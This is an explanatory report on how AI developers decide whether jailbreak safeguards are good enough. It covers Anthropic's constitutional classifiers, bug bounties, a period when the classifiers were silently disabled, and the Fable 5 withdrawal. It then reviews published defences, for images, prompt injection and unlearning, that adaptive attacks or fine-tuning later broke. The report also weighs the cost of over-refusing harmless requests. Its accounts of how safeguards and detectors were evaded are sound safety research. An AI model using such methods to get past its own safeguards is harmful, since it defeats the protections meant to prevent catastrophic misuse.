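*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that adds the losses of other organisations and individuals to the firm's own. A company could count these losses voluntarily, or a government could make it pay for them through fines or liability. The British "as low as reasonably practicable" standard goes further. It would require the step from 4 to 5, which costs $200,000 and avoids $189,000 of loss, because the cost is nowhere near grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

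### Repairing faster instead of finding more

When Majumdar and Chavan also let the developer pay for faster repair, testing often looks less attractive. In the example, doubling the speed of repair halves how long a flaw stays usable, which halves both the developer's loss from a compromise and the attacker's gain. At the original discovery rate of 1, the expected loss falls from $2.4 million to about $1.03 million, even though the developer finds no additional flaws before attackers do.

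In one of Majumdar and Chavan's calculations, a developer that can buy both kinds of protection has the same probability of compromise, 58%, as one that can buy only discovery. But the first developer's compromises last less than half as long on average, and its total cost is lower.

Repairing flaws quickly works for harms that build up while a jailbreak stays usable, such as a long fraud or hacking campaign. But a single answer that supplies the missing step in building a weapon does its damage at once, and repairing the flaw an hour later doesn't undo it. For such harms, the developer has to rely on finding flaws before anyone exploits them.

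### What the price of a safeguard leaves out

The $200,000 in the example covers only discovery. Majumdar and Chavan leave the effects on harmless use to later work, but refusing harmless requests may be the biggest drawback of a strict safeguard.

Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small rate of over-refusal affects many people. For example, a chatbot might receive 10 million harmless biology questions a month and 100 harmful ones. Tightening its classifier might stop one more harmful request a month but raise the share of harmless questions it blocks from 2% to 3%, which is another 100,000 questions. If each blocked question costs its user 10 cents' worth of time, stopping the one harmful request costs $10,000 a month. That is worth paying if the request would have helped someone cause an epidemic, but not if it came from a teenager trying to shock the chatbot.

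Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

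A stricter safeguard can also harm people who have never used the model, so counting their losses doesn't always favour one. Constantin notes that captopril, a blood-pressure drug, came from toxins in snake venom, and that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen. A classifier that can't tell such work from weapons research may delay treatments for those people.

Over-refusal can also be a reason to continue. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its classifier's rules to achieve August's 85% cut in blocked biology questions, which it measured in its own tests. A team that counted only harmful requests stopped might have seen no benefit from that work. The 85% is relative, so if "almost all" meant 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new version would still block about 14. Some of that blocking is deliberate, since the company still restricts work in areas such as virology and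 toxicology. Axios reports that a further update in September reduced cybersecurity interruptions by roughly 60% per session for some users.

Standard tests are a poor guide to how much over-refusal remains. XSTest, the over-refusal test from Kaur's audit, uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for the test, *XSTest*, covers 81 models and lists it as saturated, which usually means that scores are too close together to separate the better models. A model that no longer misreads such prompts may still refuse to help a nurse with a question about a real toxin.

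Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusal. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The weights determine how many harmless requests a model can refuse for each additional harmful one it refuses before its score falls, and a company with mostly medical customers might reasonably choose different weights. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out requests where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and over-refusal is probably hardest to avoid there.

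Further work can also delay a launch. A company can sometimes launch sooner by accepting a safeguard that refuses more harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The computing for a large automated search for jailbreaks can be expensive, as it was for OpenAI's search, which took 700,000 hours on data-centre chips. The company pays for that search only once, while a classifier that reads every request costs more to run as the product grows.

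It is easy to underestimate what is lost by keeping researchers on a safeguard, because their salaries don't reflect what they would have achieved on another project. If the only person who understands a promising monitoring technique spends six months reducing a classifier's failure rate from 1.0% to 0.9%, the monitor is delayed by six months.

Together these costs can greatly change the answer. In the investment example, suppose each unit of discovery brings another $100,000 of over-refusal, delay and computing, raising its total cost to $300,000. The best rate then falls from 4 to about 1.8, and two-thirds of attack opportunities succeed instead of half. A developer could reach that result in good faith and still be wrong if it counted its own lost customers but left out the people the attacks would harm.

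### Few flaws left, or few ideas?

Managers usually decide that returns have fallen when the red team finds fewer flaws. But the team may be finding fewer because fewer remain or because the remaining ones are harder for it to find.

A log of discovered flaws can mislead a manager about how many remain. In the 1,000-flaw example, the team finds 634 flaws in the first 100 rounds, 232 in the next 100, and 85 in the 100 after that, so the manager concludes that the safeguard is nearly clean. The log would look the same if there were another 1,000 flaws that the team's methods could never reach. Running more rounds with the same methods would make the manager more confident without finding any of them.

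The developer needs evidence from outside that log to tell the two situations apart. One source is a second team that works without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first team has found 80% of the second team's flaws. If it has also found 80% of all flaws, there are about 50 in total, and the two teams have missed about four. If the overlap were six, the same reasoning would give about 200 flaws, with about 136 missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if both teams have the same habits, so the second team should have different skills and tools.

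A developer can also test the red team against a deliberately weakened model, as Kaur suggests, and should repeat the test late in the project with new kinds of weaknesses. If the testers still find 18 of 20 planted flaws but almost nothing else, that is good evidence that the safeguard has improved. If they found 18 of 20 in the first month and find only four now, they are tired or out of ideas.

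The variety of recent findings can help indicate how much is left to find. Ten late discoveries that are all variations on known jailbreaks suggest that few new families remain, while ten from different families suggest that there are many more. Failed attempts are worth reading too, because if most of the last month's attempts reworded earlier ones, their failure is little evidence that the safeguard works. The failure of more varied attempts is still only weak evidence, since Majumdar and Chavan note that a more diverse set of attacks doesn't prove that testing can still reach every remaining flaw.

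They make a similar point about organisations that use several methods. A company that has human testers, automated tools and incident reports but rarely uses the testers is likely to miss flaws that only they could find. Incident reports are the most convincing evidence that testers missed something, but they arrive after someone has used the flaw, so a developer can't wait for them when the misuse could be catastrophic.

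A steady stream of findings can mislead in the opposite way. If new versions of a classifier keep undoing old repairs, the team may be finding the same flaws repeatedly, and more discovery won't help. Majumdar and Chavan propose keeping a growing list of attacks that every new version must block and another of harmless requests that it must allow. The second list prevents engineers from passing the test by blocking everything. A model's answers vary, so one clean retest of a repair proves little. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 clean retests to show that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time.

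A manager has good grounds to move most of the researchers to other work if the second team finds little, testers still find the planted flaws, and earlier fixes still work. If the second team finds a dozen new jailbreaks in a week, the first team may still have little left to contribute to this safeguard, and the manager should give the first team's remaining budget to the second.

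## How did Anthropic decide its biological-weapons safeguards were sufficient, and did they hold?

Anthropic could not rule out that the model it released in May 2025 could help people make biological weapons, but it argued publicly that its safeguards were good enough. It has since published enough about how they performed for outsiders to check much of that argument. Almost all of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in judging the safeguards sufficient, although several of its disclosures are unflattering.

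### The prototype and the public challenge

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Their "constitution" is a list of rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude writes many example requests and answers based on the rules, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, the company can revise the rules or add examples, then retrain the classifiers.

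Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first large test. Outsiders attacked a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win up to $15,000, a participant had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. If each hour counted as an independent attempt, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

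The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version. It let through 4.4% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary conversations, a difference that could have been due to chance in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more computing.

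In February 2025, Anthropic put this kind of system online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

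The winners' share, four out of 339 or about 1%, overstates the classifiers' strength. Anthropic later estimated that the winners took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The average participant spent only 11 hours, so most people gave up long before anyone succeeded. For judging the risk from an attacker prepared to work for weeks, the 50 hours is much more informative than the 1%. All 339 had also beaten the classifiers on at least the first question, so getting one harmful answer was fairly common.

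Some features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could fix them as jailbreaks were discovered.

### What counted as sufficient

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company hadn't established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need the protections, but it couldn't rule this out and wanted practice with them before they became essential.

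In a trial that Anthropic later summarised, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with an unguarded Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. The ratio of about 2.5 was just below the threshold of 2.8, and every plan still contained critical failures. Acting early therefore gave Anthropic some room for error, because if a safeguard turned out to be weak, the model might not yet have been very dangerous.

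ASL-3 required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that nobody could yet estimate the expected harm well enough to set a numerical target. Anthropic took the requirement to mean identifying the most likely routes to a weapon and putting "significant obstacles" in them. It rejected stricter interpretations, such as covering every route or stopping every attack, as out of proportion to the benefit. When Anthropic wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it saw changing that as the main goal.

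This was a reasonable goal, but it was fairly easy for Anthropic to declare that it had met it. Fifty hours of skilled work is a significant obstacle compared with an internet search, but it may not be enough to stop a determined group. Anthropic also published its interpretation of the standard in the same document where it concluded that it had met the standard.

In its threat model, Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks that left the model's abilities largely intact. It said in its announcement that the protections were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or keep people from getting single facts that were already widely available. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan in one session and carry it out without further help,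 but provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis.

### What Anthropic had measured

The thousands of hours of red-teaming were indirect evidence for the launch. The public challenge had tested classifiers for chemical weapons, while Opus 4 launched with classifiers for biological ones. The launch classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust as a result.

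A second bounty, which ran until shortly before launch, tested classifiers much closer to the final ones. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (Anthropic, 2025). Through this bounty and other red-teaming, Anthropic found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and identified a fix for each. The company therefore released the model knowing that people could break its classifiers, and relied on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

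In an automated test, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts. Anthropic created these attempts by applying known jailbreaks to only 25 biology questions, with 400 versions of each. If the correlation between versions of the same question were 0.1, the usual correction would reduce the 10,000 attempts to about 240 independent ones. The test showed that known attacks mostly no longer worked, which is useful to know before a launch, but it provided little evidence about what a new attacker might find.

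Evidence from the public challenge also suggested that even successful jailbreaks produced worse answers. Anthropic counted the technical details in the winning answers and in an unguarded model's answers. Averaged over the eight questions, the winning answers scored about 70% as high. Anthropic described the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher, but on one question the winning answers scored slightly better. It also noted that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which probably explains much of the gap.

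The other evidence came from a trial in which 24 novices spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the unguarded group did significantly better. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from the jailbreak, which is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' criticism of small uplift studies. Technical problems also interrupted the jailbreak group, which got an extra day to compensate. The trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that others would make the model less capable to the same degree.

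To test how quickly it could repair the classifiers, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the advanced but harmless biology questions in one test set, up from 17.9%.

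### What it judged, and the risk it accepted

Anthropic then considered each way an attacker might get sustained help. Its measurements mostly concerned publicly known jailbreaks, and its conclusions about the other routes relied more on judgement:

| Route to sustained help | Why Anthropic considered the risk low |
|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find and quick to repair |
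| Find a private one | Bounty hunters and other researchers would probably find it first |
| Buy one | The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it |
| Misuse a vetted customer's access | Anthropic checks these customers and watches for leaked credentials |
| Steal the model, or use a stolen copy | Security controls make theft very difficult for most attackers |
| Ask only harmless-looking questions | The classifiers are designed to catch this |

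Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. It gave no calculation for the figure, but publishing it let people check later whether it was right.

Even if the forecast was correct, the accepted risk was larger than it first appears. An attacker with a 90-day project would have a working jailbreak for 9 to 18 of those days. Clymer and colleagues assume three useful answers a day, which would give the attacker 27 to 54 answers. In Anthropic's own threat model, a novice needs dozens. The attacker would have to notice each jailbreak in time and put up with long interruptions. Still, the argument for safety depended heavily on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse, and the evidence for that was weak.

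### Cheaper classifiers and slower repairs

Anthropic kept working on the classifiers after the launch. Its second-generation system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a classifier that evaluates a request and its answer together, so it can detect harmful answers that look harmless on their own. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human testing, but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic put a lightweight probe in front of the classifier. It later used the same two-stage arrangement for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1.

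Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 5.4-fold saving over the more expensive classifier instead of a 40-fold one, apparently because it describes a design that relied less on probes. Either saving made the research well worth continuing after Anthropic had judged its safeguards sufficient for release. If Anthropic had moved everyone to other work in May 2025, it would have been left with a classifier that cost over 20 times as much to run.

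It is harder to say how much stronger the new system is. Testers spent 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,700 hours would be compatible with a rate of up to about one every 570 hours, a looser limit than the prototype's. The reduction in successful jailbreaks is better evidence of progress. After the same research, Anthropic had less reason to count on jailbreaks making the model less capable. Some jailbreaks reduced its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to as little as 32%, but the effect varied, and the company worried that attackers would find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

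In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it hadn't learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, which was much better than the forecast of one day in five to ten. "Publicly known" meant that people could find the jailbreak with a simple internet search. The firms Anthropic paid to watch criminal markets and private forums hadn't found any either, but it couldn't tell whether there were none or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

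The forecast about repairs was less accurate. Anthropic had repaired all but the most recent jailbreaks found by bounty hunters and outside testers, but the repairs took longer than it had hoped. The earlier experiment could have misled the company because it measured how long a classifier takes to train, while a real repair also requires people to confirm the problem, check the effect on harmless requests and release the new version.

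Slow repairs matter most for jailbreaks that an attacker finds privately. Anthropic called such private discovery unlikely in May 2025 but plausible by February, while pointing out that extensive testing had found few universal jailbreaks and that many shared the same weaknesses. It had also raised its top bounty from $26,000 to $45,000 and was averaging more than 100 active bounty hunters a month.

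Anthropic had changed two other parts of the plan. It had expected to find jailbreaks by using slower, more accurate classifiers to search past conversations, but it gave this less priority because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. It had also agreed to let one life-sciences company exempt up to 10,000 users from the classifiers. It still rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

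### Eleven months with the classifiers off

That rating turned out to be too favourable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its next risk report, in August, that its biological classifiers had blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. A setting meant for internal use, rather than a jailbreak, had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed.

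Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic said many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 others, and found a few ambiguous conversations but no clear misuse.

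The gap therefore probably did no harm, but it contradicted the original argument. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would consider any period with its classifiers down somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such periods to be rare. For 50,000 people, the classifiers were down every day for eleven months. Anthropic revised its February rating from very low to low, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also attributes to the gap. Anthropic added that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

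A much simpler test than red-teaming probably would have found this problem. Anthropic was already sending identical harmful prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to check that each blocked the same things, but it didn't include the contractor platforms because it hadn't thought of them as a place where misuse could happen. More red-teaming wouldn't have found the problem, because the testers attacked classifiers that were switched on.

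The same platforms caused a second incident. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of the access only from an outside tip, and closed it within 90 minutes of confirming the tip.

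### Fable 5 and the June withdrawal

Anthropic's next major decision about whether its safeguards were sufficient came on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to a copy kept by the writer Gwern Branwen, the launch post called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released the model then mainly because it had become more confident in the safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that outside testers in a bounty program had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

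The decision on biology was easier to defend than the one in 2025 because Anthropic blocked almost the whole subject, so it didn't need a classifier to separate dangerous questions from similar harmless ones. The trouble began with cybersecurity, where Anthropic was trying to allow more.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not detail the security concern, but the company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak.

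Later evidence supports this. Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, also linked the order to a jailbreak report from Amazon, but said that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 and that the White House was worried about China. Hellard wrote in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly discussed the matter with officials. A jailbreak almost certainly prompted the order, but the government may have had other reasons too. None of these accounts connects the order with biological weapons.

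Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. When the company tested less capable models, several found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

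The episode shows how much a release decision can depend on who sets the standard. Anthropic had always accepted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and had built its safeguards mainly to prevent universal ones. The government withdrew two models over what Anthropic considered a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Even if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak's severity, the models it had judged safe enough to release were on the market for only three days. The withdrawal is little evidence of whether the biological safeguards worked. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in any domain when it tested the model in July.

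### How OpenAI's evidence compares

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent with the biological safeguards it uses for highly capable models, though it had not established that the model needed them. Like Anthropic, it relies partly on the assumption that an attacker would need help many times. Outside tests of OpenAI's later models measure performance on particular sets of requests, and SecureBio and FAR.AI got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike Anthropic's February report, these tests don't check a forecast.

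### Was the original decision right?

Releasing Opus 4 still looks reasonable, because the model may not have needed the safeguards and the kind of jailbreak that worried Anthropic most stayed rarer than the company had predicted, at least until February 2026. But two later developments make the 2025 argument a poor basis for releasing a more dangerous model today.

Attacks may no longer need much human effort. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated red-teaming system with participants in that year's biological bounties. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic built the system, and an outsider might not be able to make one as good. Still, an estimate of 50 skilled hours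 per jailbreak is much less reassuring if a program can do the work in a day or two.

The attackers may also not be novices. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted attempts at biological misuse, among other harms, over the previous eight months. All but one of the cases in that report involved only its less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the findings included "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Such developers may need only a few answers to difficult questions, and the 2025 analysis provided its weakest assurance about that kind of help.

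Anthropic seems to have recognised this by the time it released Fable 5. It said the model could significantly help a malicious actor, and cited American intelligence about states that probably maintain biological weapons programmes. The remaining limits on biology questions are much stricter than the policy Anthropic considered sufficient for Opus 4, and the change in likely attackers is a good reason for the stricter limits.

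## Which defences were declared successful and then failed?

Anthropic had people spend thousands of hours trying to beat its classifiers, adjusting their attacks as they went, before it relied on them. Most published defences have faced easier tests. Many looked almost perfect until someone designed an attack specifically against them. The best-documented cases come from academic research, where defenders usually release their code and anyone can test it again.

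### Image classifiers, 2015 to 2022

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers usually look for one by following the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed a little.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network on the images, then a second on the first one's probabilities (for instance, 80% likely to be a 7), which was supposed to make the second less sensitive to small changes in an image. They tested the defence with an attack that some of them had helped develop. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs. Papernot and McDaniel reported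 in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also withstood a second existing attack.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified the original attack and succeeded on 96.4% of the digits. The modified attack also succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones. The original attack had failed because distillation made the numbers entering the network's final step about 80 times larger, which threw off the attack's calculations. Misleading images were still as common as before. Papernot and colleagues had assumed that such images must be rare if a good attack found almost none.

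A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three new attacks that achieved a 100% success rate on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), from the original line of research, acknowledged that attackers could now evade the defence and proposed a new version.

The same mistake was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, so that attacks that follow the gradient fail even though images that fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues worked around this under the conditions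 set out in each defence's paper, breaking six defences completely and one partially. Under attack, the six classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly.

The other two defences used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The better known of these still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, and its published claims held up, partly because they were modest.

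*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives researchers a checklist based on earlier failures. They should state exactly which attackers a defence is meant to stop, assume those attackers know how it works, and try as hard as possible to break it themselves. The paper calls defending against someone unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". Researchers should also release the code and trained model, and check that their attack works. If an attack can change an image without limit and still doesn't succeed every time, the attack is faulty.

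They also warned that a useless defence could satisfy every item on the list. The warning was sensible, because tests soon began to look adaptive when they were not. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from near zero in 2017 to nearly all. They then attacked thirteen recent defences and weakened every one, most to the level of an undefended network. The researchers who proposed these defences had often tested them with attacks designed for earlier ones.

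Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of useless gradients but cautioned that the signs might miss some cases. By 2022, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers were treating the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound.

### Twelve language-model defences, tested again

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations repeated the exercise for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI system reads, such as an email, that makes the system act against its user's wishes. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retest, automated attacks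 that adjusted to each defence's responses did far better:

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Attack success rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
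| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for tampering with a hidden test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares a normal run with a hidden second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

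Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported a rate of 2%. Data Sentinel had reported missing almost no attacks.

These results misled people because the tests mostly reused published attacks. Several of the defences had also been trained on known attacks, on the premise that new ones would be similar, so testing them with similar attacks was bound to overstate how well they worked. MELON and Data Sentinel relied instead on the attacker not knowing a secret, but MELON failed 76% of the time even against an attacker who knew nothing about it.

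Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. A developer who ran only the automated search would have missed almost a third of those failures.

The retest shows little about how much effort an attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken and deliberately allowed themselves plenty of computing. Some of the twelve may still deter a casual attacker, as Nasr and colleagues say of the detectors. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve.

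None of the twelve held up in the retest, but some later defences have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.02% if the attacks had been independent.

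*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a text filter with a mathematically proved rule that untrusted text can't authorise an action. The filter stopped 94% of fixed attacks but did slightly worse against attackers who adapted. The rule held against all of those attackers, so attacks that got past the filter could make the system write a haiku but couldn't give it new powers.

Both successes protect something narrow enough for a program to check exactly. A program can look for a known password in an answer or refuse to send an email the user never asked for. It is much harder to write an exact rule for whether a biology answer would help someone build a weapon, so developers have to use classifiers, which can be wrong.

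Defences that depend on a model's judgement still do worse when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one for each of several defences. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 tries and 66% at the full budget. Either figure would be accurate in an announcement, but readers would need to know the attacker's budget to interpret it.

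*AlcaTRAz* (2026) makes a narrower claim. Its experiments measure only attackers who don't know the defence exists, and it explicitly makes no claim about attackers who know the defence's exact rule. This is very weak evidence by the 2019 checklist's standard, but the paper claims no more than it tested.

### Dangerous knowledge that came back

Once a company releases an open-weight model, it can't monitor users, ban them or repair a jailbreak. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further), and a few steps are often enough to undo its refusal training. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model in a way that survives later training.

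*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning could undo most of the effect of RMU, an earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. An unprotected Llama 3 model scored 70.5% on multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous expertise, where guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the score to 31.2%, but fine-tuning raised it back to 64.9% on average, so RMU had made the knowledge hard to reach without really removing it.

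TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The model's score was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after 26 different ones. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. The first version of the paper claimed that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) retested TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests five times, shuffling the training examples differently each time. In some runs, the RepNoise model ended up almost as harmful as the unprotected model, and TAR also failed in some runs. Changing the training software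 or the wording of the test questions could also reverse a result.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, found that their original test was flawed. A software library had not applied their random settings, so they had tested TAR only on orderings already used in its training. With the error fixed, TAR still held for 500 steps but became unreliable by 1,000. They published the explanation and now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, about a tenth of the original figure.

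Qi and colleagues would like more claims with specific limits like this one, and cite the ratings for safes as an example. A policymaker deciding whether to allow the release of a dangerous model could use the claim that its safeguard withstands "500 steps of fine-tuning", but could easily be misled by the term "tamper-resistant".

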